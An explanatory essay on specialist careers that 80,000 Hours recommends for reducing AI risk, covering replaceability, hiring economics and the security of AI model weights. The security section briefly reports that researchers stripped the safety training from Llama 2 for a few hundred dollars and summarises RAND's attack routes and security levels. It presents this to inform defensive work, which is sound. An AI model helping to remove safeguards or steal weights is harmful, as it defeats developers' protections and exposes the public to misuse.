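# Specialist AI-related career paths: information security, China expertise and hardware

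## Who gives this advice and how the three paths joined the list

Since 2018, a small circle of advisers has come to recommend specialist careers in information security, China expertise and AI hardware as ways to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by advanced AI. The chief adviser is 80,000 Hours, a British careers charity. Staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made the early case for information security.

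Both organisations give great weight to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The argument is that people who will live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, there could be vastly more of them, and some present choices may determine how their lives go or whether they live at all. 80,000 Hours (2026) lists longtermism among its founding assumptions, along with a commitment to judge uncertain actions by their expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added together). It adds that it does not take these calculations literally and tries not to break common-sense moral rules to achieve a higher expected value. A reader can reject longtermism and still find the career advice reasonable, because a disaster within the next few decades would also harm people who are alive now.

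### The adviser and the funder

80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the most effective ways of doing good. It runs a website, a podcast, a video programme, a job board, a headhunting service and free one-to-one advice. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported 1,317 advising calls, 5,498 published vacancies and 6.6 million website visits for 2024, at a cost of about $10.4 million. It had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors that year. In 2020, when it first suggested careers in security and hardware, it had about 15, who covered every problem and career on the site. It has since grown to 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update* on late 2025, but only six of them worked on the website, where the career reviews appear. Until April 2025 the charity was part of a larger body, the Effective Ventures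 Foundation, but it is now independent.

Coefficient Giving, which took its present name in November 2025, is a grantmaker that has been funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It spends part of its money on reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

Coefficient Giving has also long been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so their agreement that a career is promising is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be. 80,000 Hours also points readers interested in China to Coefficient Giving for study funding, and would-be founders of security organisations to one of its incubators. Still, a funder that reads hundreds of proposals is well placed to notice which skills its grantees cannot find.

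### How 80,000 Hours ranks careers

The ranking starts with problems and only then turns to jobs. 80,000 Hours compares problems by their importance (often called scale), their tractability and their neglectedness, which is a matter of how few people and resources already go to them. The usual way to set this out is as a product in which the middle terms cancel:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

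Those three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The arguments for specialist careers rely heavily on neglectedness. One newcomer enlarges a field of 100 people by 1%, but a field of 10,000 by only 0.01%. If the two fields' problems are equally large and equally responsive to effort, the newcomer does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. That is a big assumption, since a field can be small because there is little useful work to do in it.

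80,000 Hours ranks advanced AI first by this method. It thinks that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, that only a few thousand people work on the problem, and that people can still influence the laws and norms around AI.

80,000 Hours described its four steps for getting from problems to careers in a thread about one of its updates. It lists the most pressing problems, identifies what is holding up progress on each, finds careers that would help and that at least 30 people could pursue, and then ranks those careers by impact, assuming the same personal fit for all of them. Personal fit means how well a particular person is likely to do in a career compared with others who might enter it. Holding it constant is sensible for comparing careers in general, but it removes what varies most between readers. 80,000 Hours warned in the September 2025 version of its careers overview that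 the best openings in a lower-ranked path will often beat most openings in a higher-ranked one.

The assessment also includes career capital, the skills, contacts and credentials that make later work more effective. A path rates higher if someone who doesn't get the ideal job still gains something employers want. All three specialisms do well on this measure, which comes up in each of their reviews.

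### Companies, weights and chips

An AI company here means a firm that builds large general-purpose AI systems. The best-known Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. These firms train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data while a program repeatedly adjusts a long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and can remove its safeguards. This risk explains the interest in information security, which is the work of protecting computers and data from theft, leaks and tampering.

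80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* defines an AI chip as a semiconductor specialised in the operations common in training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and Google's Tensor Processing Units are examples. Developers need thousands of these chips, running for months, to train a leading model. The computing power the chips supply is called "compute". Because the chips are physical and countable and come from few suppliers, some researchers hope to steer AI development by tracking or restricting them, an approach called compute governance.

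### From 2018 to 2022

China expertise was the first of the three paths to join the list. In early 2018, Todd and Tse (2018) announced in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* that 80,000 Hours had added "China specialists" to the list it was still preparing of "priority paths", the careers it ranked highest in impact. 80,000 Hours announced the finished list of ten paths in *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*.

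The China guide covered AI, biosecurity, foreign policy, nuclear weapons and factory farming. Its central claim was that China mattered to all of these, but few people in effective altruism knew much about the country. In the current edition, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, 80,000 Hours says it commissioned one expert to spend several weeks on Chinese careers, and calls the result "very preliminary". The charity aimed the path at people interested in China who are better at the humanities than at quantitative work. It thought readers with strong quantitative skills would probably do better to work directly on AI or biological risks.

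Information security joined the list through the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who both worked there, published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, urging some readers to consider security careers as a way to reduce catastrophic risks. They had found few security experts with that focus and predicted high demand for them over the following ten years. According to 80,000 Hours, Muehlhauser now leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI governance and international policy.

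80,000 Hours took up the idea in August 2020 in a blog post, *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, which also suggested AI hardware for the first time. 80,000 Hours asked six advisers which paths more people in the effective altruism community should explore, and which ones people, including 80,000 Hours itself, undervalued. If two of the six named the same path, that counted as a presumption in favour of listing it. The list had fourteen entries, including journalism, formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as intended) and becoming a specialist on Russia or India.

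This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it doesn't test them well. The question invited suggestions that 80,000 Hours had not yet looked into, and two people in a small community could easily have got the same idea from the same post. The charity wrote that security "might be as promising for many people as our priority paths" but that it had not spent much time on the question. It was even less sure about hardware, where it offered what it called a commonsense argument that if AI is important and chips are an important input, people who understand chips will find some way to be useful. It had not come across any research laying out specific strategies, and told readers that they would have to think creatively about how to have an impact.

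Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours narrowed its China path. In February 2022 it released *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2022), a separate review that dropped pandemics, farming and nuclear weapons and dealt only with AI. This review replaced the broad guide among the top paths, though the guide stayed online. Anyone who had started learning Mandarin in 2018 to work on biosecurity was now following the less favoured version of the advice.

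### From 2023 to 2026

80,000 Hours added information security to its list of priority career paths in 2023. In 2020 the charity had given a lack of investigation as its reason for leaving the path off, but it had since written a full career review. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* lists theft of AI models and of dangerous biological information as the main concerns. It also reports that people at key organisations, particularly AI companies, described security roles as very important and hard to fill. For readers worried about the risk of choosing this path, it cites a US government projection that jobs for security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. It sets what sounds like a low bar for entry, asking for "some technical knack" and a prospect of enjoying the work.

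AI hardware got its full review the same year. By then the gap that 80,000 Hours had noticed in 2020 had partly closed, since compute governance had become a small research field with published papers and think tanks that hired. According to a prediction-market question, *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact* (2024), the charity settled on a list of eleven priority paths in December 2023, which included all three specialisms.

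In early 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its proactive work on one problem, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Its main stated reason was that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. One commenter objected that a careers service for many causes, built over thirteen years, would be very hard to replace, and asked for the AI work to go under a new name. The charity replied that the change was smaller than it looked, because AI had been its top-ranked problem for years (since 2016, by its own account).

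The change mostly helped the three specialisms, because each already had a version that dealt with AI. The ranked overview of September 2025 put security fourth, hardware fifth and China-related AI work sixth, behind AI policy, technical research on AI safety, and the prevention of pandemics. Work on China and other global problems appeared further down, in an unranked section. 80,000 Hours has since narrowed its focus further. It explained in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (July 2026) that it had stopped recommending jobs to experienced people if the work does not engage with the changes it expects from AI, though it still posts junior roles in other areas because they build career capital.

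80,000 Hours also updated two of the three reviews in 2026, the China and AI review in February and the security review in June, according to its publication list, *All our research*. The security review changed more and is now titled *AI security*. It no longer gives biology as a separate reason for entering the field, and it counts containing misbehaving AI systems and checking international agreements as security work, alongside preventing theft. A technically minded beginner could take the 2023 advice as meant for them, but the 2026 text is mainly for people who already work in security, on the grounds that they can learn what they need to know about AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn security.

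### Where the ratings stand

In each career review, 80,000 Hours rates the path and notes how thoroughly it has investigated it. "Recommended" means that the career may be the best way for a well-suited person to have a social impact. The next rating down, "sometimes recommended", means that the career will be the best option for some people who are an especially good fit.

In June 2026, the page's rating for information security changed from "Recommended" to "Recommended for those with security experience", which matches the text better.

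The China rating is harder to follow. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, the current review, has the lowest rating of the three and is labelled a "shallow investigation". The older version, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, which lists institutes "as of 2021", already had both the rating and the label, so they predate February 2026. But in September 2025 the overview still listed this path sixth and described it as "top-recommended". Either the rating fell in the last months of 2025, or the overview and the review were inconsistent for some time. The broad 2018 guide is still labelled "Recommended" and "medium-depth", which puts it above the AI version that replaced it on the list of top paths, most likely because nobody has updated the old label.

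80,000 Hours no longer gives its career paths a numbered ranking. In June 2026 its *Top career paths* page marked six careers as a "key bottleneck", including grantmaking, US electoral politics and technical governance. The page also listed information security, hardware and China expertise, but did not mark them. The demotion may be smaller for hardware than for the other two, because some of the work a hardware expert might do could well fall under technical governance.

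| Path | Latest rating | Stated depth of investigation | Age of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security | Recommended for those with security experience | In-depth | Rewritten June 2026 |
| AI hardware | Recommended | Medium-depth | Estimates date from mid-2023 |
| China-related AI safety and governance | Sometimes recommended, depending on personal fit | Shallow | Updated February 2026 |
| China–Western coordination (the broad guide) | Recommended | Medium-depth | First published February 2018 |

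## The general argument for training a few specialists

Security engineers, China analysts and chip designers do very different work, but the case for training as any of them has much the same structure. Zabel and Muehlhauser came close to setting out the whole of it in their 2019 post on security. In general form it goes like this:

1. A particular skill will make a difference to how the arrival of advanced AI turns out.
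2. Very few people who have the skill also plan their careers around preventing a global catastrophe.
3. Ordinary hiring will not close this gap.
4. A specialist with that motive will do better in a key post than the person the employer would otherwise have hired.
5. People who train and then fail to get such a post will still have a good career.

The conclusion is that some people suited to the work should train for it. Most of the argument concerns how much good a successful specialist does. Another premise is that people who don't succeed can still have good careers, which limits what they lose by trying. This matters because the training takes years, and the jobs may not exist when people finish.

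The opening premise is easy to accept too quickly, as the "commonsense argument" that 80,000 Hours gave for hardware in 2020 shows. Data centres also need electricity and concrete, but that alone is a poor reason to become an electrician. The premise needs more specific support, such as a decision that officials will get wrong without expert advice, or a job that nobody else can do.

### A scarce skill or a scarce combination

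When a skill is scarce, employers raise pay, more students choose the subject, and the shortage eases after some years. Security had this kind of shortage in 2019. Senior people in the field told Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a "seller's market", and talented experts could often choose between jobs with six- or seven-figure pay. Such a shortage alone would give people worried about catastrophes no special reason to enter the field, since someone who only wanted the salary would do just as well.

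Their argument is about a narrower shortage, of people who have the skill and also want to use it against catastrophic risks. Higher pay attracts skilled people but doesn't make them care about those risks. Open Philanthropy looked for a security expert and failed to find one. The job it offered was unusual, with no standard title and less prestige than a post at a large technology company. Someone who already cared about the risks would mind these drawbacks less.

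80,000 Hours took a few years to make the same distinction in general terms. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, popularised the idea that some problems lack able people more than they lack money in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). Three years later, 80,000 Hours conceded in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* that the phrase had misled people, because fields lack specific skills and seldom lack talent in general. For example, AI work needed operations staff who could both run a small nonprofit and understand the long-term issues around AI. A narrower profile is harder to hire for and fewer readers can fit it, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help.

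The same article explains why employers don't simply pay more. Suppose an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises everyone's salary by 10% to attract one more person. The ten raises add up to one full salary, so the new hire effectively costs about twice the old salary.

An employer can get someone with both the specialist skill and a concern about AI risk in two ways. They can teach the skill to someone who is already concerned, which takes years, or interest an expert in the risks, which may take much less time. For security, 80,000 Hours now mostly favours the second approach, as its 2026 rewrite shows. Anyone who argues for training beginners therefore also has to argue that too few existing experts can be persuaded to care about the risks.

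### Would someone else do the job anyway?

How much a specialist adds depends on what would happen if that person turned the job down. Effective altruists call this question replaceability, and 80,000 Hours made it a key idea in its early years. William MacAskill, one of its co-founders, presented the idea to academic readers in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014). The usual illustration is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would have taken the job, the first surgeon's counterfactual impact (the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise) is less than 100 lives saved.

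A worker's impact is smaller if someone else would have done the job anyway, but it is hard to say how much smaller. In 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Todd tried to correct some exaggerated versions of this idea. He noted that the employer might find nobody else at that salary, that the best candidate might be much better than the next one, and that the person who loses the post can do something else useful. He apologised for the charity's earlier, simpler presentation, which may have put people off jobs in high-impact organisations.

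Economics offers a way to estimate part of the effect. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan worked through it in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), starting from the question of how many extra jobs come into being when one more person enters a field. In a competitive market the newcomer pushes wages down very slightly. Employers respond by creating jobs, and some other workers respond by leaving. This gives:

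extra jobs per entrant = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

The elasticities measure how strongly employers (demand) and workers (supply) react to a change in pay. If both react equally, each person who enters the field adds half a job to it. The figure is probably lower in banking or consulting, where people can easily move to another industry, and close to zero where a licensing body fixes the number of places. For highly specialised posts, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought the market model might not apply. An employer that hires every suitable candidate gains close to one extra worker for each one who accepts.

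Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, called this "threshold hiring" and thought it common in finance and software. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had written his own analysis of replaceability, replied that somebody has to set the threshold, and that firms can raise it as more people enter a field, so in the long run hiring looks much more like ordinary supply and demand. His reply is good for a trading firm but weaker for a small think tank, where a grant or a manager's time is more likely to limit hiring.

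Many people could replace a chip designer at Nvidia, but very few could replace the same designer in a job advising a government on chip rules. How easily a specialist can be replaced therefore depends at least as much on the job as on the skill, and the argument for training specialists applies to only a small share of the jobs in each field.

### Why the first few may matter most

In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd pointed out that most fields have diminishing returns, so the 1,000th doctor achieves less than the tenth. In a very small field, returns may fall early. A think tank with no hardware expert may propose chip rules that no factory could follow. One engineer can prevent that, but a fiftieth would mostly check work that the other 49 could have checked.

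80,000 Hours says in a note to its hardware review that some parts of the subject had no expert among the people working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and that "just a single person" who knew about them could add a lot. It leaves open whether the field needs many more experts or only a few.

Early specialists can also make later hiring easier. Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that trusted advisers in the field would help. But the first person into a niche may find no suitable job, no manager who understands the work and no colleagues to learn from. The fifth could therefore well achieve more than the first, even if the fiftieth achieves less than either.

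### An invented example

Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose that 60 people train for 20 posts, which employers will fill regardless. A trained specialist in a post does 100 units of good, while the next-best hire, an outsider who never heard the advice, would do 70. Each successful trainee therefore adds 30. Only one in three succeeds, so the expected gain is 10 per trainee. If each trainee could instead have had a safe career worth 8, training is slightly better.

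If the next-best hire would deliver 85, the gain falls to 15 per post and 5 per trainee, and the safe career is the better choice, even though the specialists are as good and the posts as important as before. If the 40 people who fail have a fallback career worth 3, this adds 2 to the average, because two-thirds of the trainees end up there.

| Value of the next-best hire | Expected gain without a fallback | Expected gain with a fallback worth 3 | Safe alternative |
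|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 85 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Training stops being worthwhile once the next-best hire delivers more than 76, or more than 82 if there is a fallback. The recommendation can therefore depend on whether a substitute would be 75% or 85% as good, which is hard to judge from a few interviews. Vacancies affect the result even more. If one post in five would otherwise stay empty, the pessimistic figure rises from 5 to almost 11.

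The figure of 10 is an average for the group, so it can overstate the value of one more trainee. When 60 trainees compete for 20 posts, anyone who drops out would probably be replaced by another trainee. If all 60 are equally good, the sixtieth adds nothing to the 20 posts and has given up a career worth 8. So an adviser who is right that the group should exist could still do harm by enlarging it.

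### How good is the next-best hire?

People looking for work in effective altruism often doubt that it is short of talent. Siobhan Ball, in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), described applying for about 25 jobs in or near the movement. Each drew hundreds of candidates, and one drew more than 1,200. In the replies, one person said most of those 1,200 applications were careless or automated, and a member of 80,000 Hours' staff reported between 91 and 137 applicants in each of five hiring rounds. A recruiter from the animal movement found that employers had reposted 18% of the jobs that the recruiter's organisation classed as high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest. But the high-impact class included jobs chosen because the skills were scarce, so part of the difference comes from the definition.

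According to Ball, most of these jobs require general skills in areas such as marketing and fundraising. A large number of applicants for them is weak evidence about whether a think tank can find someone who has designed chips.

The best applicant may be hard to replace even when many people apply. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes a simple spreadsheet simulation. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best and second-best applicants shrinks as the pool grows, and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far above the rest, the gap can widen as more people apply, because a bigger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional.

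The result depends on how many people the employer wants to hire. In the log-normal version, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. So a lone chip expert at a small institute could be very hard to replace, while one of ten security engineers hired together by an AI company could be easy to replace. The author was unsure which distribution fits real jobs, and found that mistakes in assessing candidates shrink the advantage of picking the apparent best.

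Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, published in January 2025, covers 25 people at a meeting of effective altruist decision-makers. They estimated how much money would compensate their organisation for hiring its second choice instead of its first, and how much for leaving the post empty. The averages were $88,737 and $272,222 for a junior post, and $455,278 and $1,450,000 for a senior one. Both pairs of figures make the runner-up worth roughly two-thirds as much as the first choice, close to the 70 in the invented example.

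That match is weak evidence, because the sample was tiny, the organisers had chosen attendees with branding and funding decisions in mind, and some respondents found the questions too hard. One commenter on Ball's post pointed out that the averages imply an employer should be as happy with its first choice working about two-thirds of full time as with its second choice working full time. The commenter found this implausible for most jobs, and doubted that an employer would pick the same winner if it repeated a hiring round with different questions.

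The impact of taking a job also depends on what the runner-up does instead. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a chain in which a software developer takes a job at one charity, the next-best candidate goes to a second charity, and the person displaced there moves to a third. Each charity ends up with somebody slightly better. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that the value of this chain depends on the displaced person's priorities. A motivated runner-up may take another post that reduces catastrophic risk, whereas a conventional security engineer may go back to a bank. A specialist who displaces the motivated runner-up probably improves the original post less, but the runner-up's work elsewhere makes up for some of the difference.

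### Does shared concern improve the work?

Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that specialists who already cared about catastrophic risks might focus more on attacks by states and on problems specific to very advanced AI. They thought these specialists might also be more used to making explicit forecasts and cost-effectiveness estimates. These are reasonable guesses, but an employer could also get a focus on state attackers by putting it in the job description.

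A better reason is that managers can't check everything. According to *Organizational alignment*, the harder it is for outsiders to understand an organisation's goals, the more it needs staff who share them. *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement* summarises a discussion in which people urged caution about using those who share the cause for work that is easy to monitor. A manager can see whether the servers have the latest updates, but will struggle to tell whether an analyst has spent the year on the right question. If this reasoning is right, shared concern is valuable in research, strategy and advice, and adds much less to routine security work.

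Requiring it also has drawbacks. *Hiring non-EA Talent* objects that the requirement shrinks a pool that is already too small. CarlaZoeC argues in *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* that a movement with such uncertain aims is bound to make errors, and that it becomes worse at noticing them when everybody thinks alike. Specialists are useful partly because they know things that force other people to change their plans. Someone who learned Mandarin or chip design because of a particular theory about AI may be slow to report that the theory is wrong. In the invented example, if narrower judgement cuts the specialist's output from 100 to 90, the expected gain falls from 10 to below 7, which is less than the safe career offers.

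### Demand forecasts and crowding

Forecasts of demand for specialists come largely from the people who want to hire them. Zabel and Muehlhauser, for example, were recruiting when they made theirs. Such estimates can be too high even when employers are honest, because employers lose little if too many people train. An extra applicant takes them an hour or two to assess and may turn out to be the best, while the applicant spends years training.

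Organisations may sincerely report a great need for staff and still hire few people. In surveys by 80,000 Hours in 2017 and 2018, the median leader of an effective altruist organisation would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. Yet these organisations had together hired only about 30 to 50 people in a year. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, 80,000 Hours staff explained that the question was about people the organisation had already found, trained and come to trust. New recruits still have to be trained and earn that trust, and senior staff can manage only a few at a time, so an organisation may turn good people away even when it badly needs them.

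One commenter there imagined a 23-year-old management consultant who leaves a promising job because of such figures and becomes a "perennial applicant". The commenter wanted employers to publish the number of applicants per place. 80,000 Hours made a similar suggestion in 2018, noting that employers typically accept between 1% and 10% of applicants. Even an employer three times as keen to hire as average would reject most applicants. The charity advised readers to test their fit on a small scale and keep a backup plan.

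Publicity makes the odds worse in a small niche. If there are only ten posts and an article still persuades 60 people to train, the expected gain in the invented example drops from 10 to 5, even with the next-best hire at 70. Each reader hears about the same gap without knowing how many others are preparing to fill it. 80,000 Hours' minimum of 30 people per path gives some protection, but readers can't use it to judge when enough people have started training.

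Skill gaps can also close before trainees enter the field. 80,000 Hours reported in the same article that some jobs that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now attracted so many good applicants that employers couldn't distinguish between the best ones. Employers usually describe their needs for the next year or so, but someone building skills has to think 5 to 20 years ahead.

### When the fallback pays better

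A well-paid fallback makes training safer for the trainee, but it doesn't automatically benefit others. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that people who never find a post related to catastrophic risk would still have a lucrative profession with intellectually engaging work. In the invented example, that profession is worth 3 units only if it leads to something else, such as donations or a later move into a relevant job.

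The later move may never happen. In its hardware review, 80,000 Hours warns that people may prefer industry jobs to lower-paid ones in policy and research. The impact of those industry jobs could be ambiguous or even negative, because better chips speed up AI development. It suggests saving more than usual, giving away earnings above a set level, and staying in a community that helps people live up to their values. If the fallback did 3 units of harm, the expected gain of 10 in the invented example would fall to 8, no better than the safe career.

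There is also a trade-off between having a good fallback and being hard to replace. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested training in a top industry team, such as the one at Google. Many employers will pay for that experience, so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk also acquire it. Far fewer employers want rarer knowledge, such as how to check whether a country is keeping to an agreement on AI chips. The more trainees specialise in such knowledge, the less competition they face for the posts that need it, but the less they have to fall back on if those posts never appear.

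## Information security: keeping advanced AI from being stolen

Training in information security is a fairly safe career choice because people who do it can fall back on well-paid work. Whether it also benefits the world depends on what thieves would do with a stolen AI system and whether a few more specialists could stop them.

### The case from 2019

Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted that as AI systems become more capable, states and other attackers will put more money and skill into stealing them from the leading projects. Theft could allow a malicious or careless group to become the first to use a very powerful system that it couldn't have built itself. It could also worsen a race between developers, who might then deploy their systems before doing enough testing or alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

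A skilled security team would make both outcomes less likely, especially if its members understood the stakes. Zabel and Muehlhauser also hoped that a security specialist inside a leading project would press for protection against accidents as well as misuse.

The reasoning depends on two assumptions, neither backed by an estimate. The first is that the thief would be less careful with the AI than the victim, since a theft by one reckless developer from another changes less. The second is that a better security team would make a real difference against a state, which can keep trying for years.

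The case for information security also rests on biological research that would be dangerous if stolen. Someone studying defences against disease may record a weakness so that others can fix it, but a thief could use the same record to plan an attack. Such worries were already hampering the work of Open Philanthropy and its grantees. Zabel and Muehlhauser had the impression that many biosecurity specialists in the national security community believed some states were running bioweapons programmes. States were also the most likely source of sophisticated cyberattacks, so the same governments might be able both to steal the research and to use it. Better security would prevent leaks and let researchers study questions they would otherwise avoid.

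Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018. It wanted someone to work out which protective measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers, help grantees adopt them, and build a field of specialists who cared about catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy still had not found anyone when Zabel and Muehlhauser published their post in 2019.

The search failed partly because technology companies competed for candidates and partly because the job was unusual. Open Philanthropy was also especially cautious about whom it hired, because the new expert would probably see sensitive information and know the weak points of the systems that held it. It also feared that grantees would feel obliged to work with its expert despite misgivings, because it funded their work. Hiring someone who cared about catastrophic risks would not have removed that worry.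 One failed search for an unusual post is weak evidence of a general shortage, although AI companies later told 80,000 Hours that they also found security posts hard to fill.

### What a thief would take

The fullest public account of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation. The report concentrates on weights because they combine the computing power, data and research that make a leading model expensive. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model costs much less, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, 1% of GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 150 billion tokens.

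The developer also can't monitor a stolen copy or cut off a user who asks it for help with a weapon. The model's safety training offers little protection, because a thief can remove it. Ladish (2024) explained in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that his research group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released publicly. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and worked on security at Anthropic until 2022.

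RAND listed 38 methods that could help an attacker get to the weights, most of them familiar from ordinary espionage. Attackers can break in over a network, recruit or plant an insider, go through a supplier, or get physical access to the machines. Strong protection against one of these does little against the others. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about several methods, but they generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

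Organizations with strong reasons to protect their secrets have often failed to do so. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter aircraft, whose intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. Chinese attackers obtained many of the designs by first breaking into less secure companies that worked on the project. In 2022, a hacking group that Ladish described as not far from a bunch of teenagers got into Nvidia by tricking people and stole source code and the login details of 71,000 employees.

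AI models have leaked as well. RAND counted one clear leak of a model that was then among the best and one arguable case, citing news reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak caused a catastrophe, but those models could do far less than today's.

Weights have one advantage over most secrets because they are large. By 2024 RAND was assuming that leading models filled terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and prevent. Earlier, when 80,000 Hours interviewed Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, it noted that a trained model might take up only a few gigabytes and run on an ordinary laptop. Few people need to read the whole file, so a company can let its staff use a model through an interface that resists copying.

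### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its scale largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were government security specialists, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. They then collected attack methods, keeping those with evidence of real use or enough support from the experts. The experts rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company. RAND then generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which attackers score above 1 for the method it is meant to block. Eight of the methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for the stronger ones, so a company that worries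 only about criminals can do without the defences against those eight.

| Level | Attackers it should keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs and mass email scammers |
| SL3 | Well-resourced groups without state backing, and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Moderately capable states, or top states for which the target is a low priority |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them |

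The scores summarise expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave comments instead of numbers. They agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, most of whose operations never become known. SL4 and SL5 therefore rest on weaker evidence than the lower levels, and RAND warned that its estimates might understate the danger.

According to Ladish, RAND's interim report suggested that the research needed to reach SL5 could take as long as five years. It would include developing special security chips, like those that protect the data on a phone. Ladish's own rough guess was that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. He also thought companies would need the government's help. Only a state's own hackers can show whether defences would hold against another state, and governments are better placed to screen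 staff for spies and to put armed guards on a data centre.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first technical standard, developed with AI companies and government partners. It covers only measures that take years to plan, such as constructing facilities, buying hardware and building an organisation's abilities. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

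### Where companies stand in 2026

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which summarises the same report, puts them below SL3. Either rating puts both companies within reach of a capable government.

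The two assessments are hard to compare, because one was an outsider's guess and the other comes from unnamed sources. Taken at face value, they suggest the companies moved up by less than one level in almost three years, while their models became far more powerful. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people in early 2024, and Ladish said it would soon double again, so a failure to hire doesn't explain the slow progress there. Hiring security staff evidently isn't enough to reach SL4, though Anthropic might have been less secure without them.

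At the end of November, Anthropic indicated that its security was not good enough for its next model. Amodei (2026), who heads the company, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

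In the discussion under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic's normal cycle would have moved it on to other stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Even a real pause can't bring the company to SL5, since six weeks is too short to build a secure facility. But it could be long enough to fix known weaknesses, which matters for a company around SL3.

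### From guarding secrets to "AI security"

80,000 Hours published its full review of information security in 2023. The review, by Jarrah Bloomfield, opens with the 2016 theft of emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Russian hackers sent a forged warning to the campaign's chair, John Podesta, and the campaign's IT team mistakenly called it legitimate. The example is unrelated to AI, but it fits the review's view that security is a support job, much like operations, whose value depends mainly on how much good the organisation does. The review's suitable employers included AI companies, researchers working on dangerous genetic sequences, and foundations holding sensitive information.

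Many of the jobs Bloomfield had in mind were quite ordinary. A small nonprofit may have only one security specialist, who sets up its systems, checks them for weaknesses and persuades colleagues to accept extra steps when they log in. Bloomfield warned that some employers care only about passing audits, and that security staff there often realise they are achieving very little.

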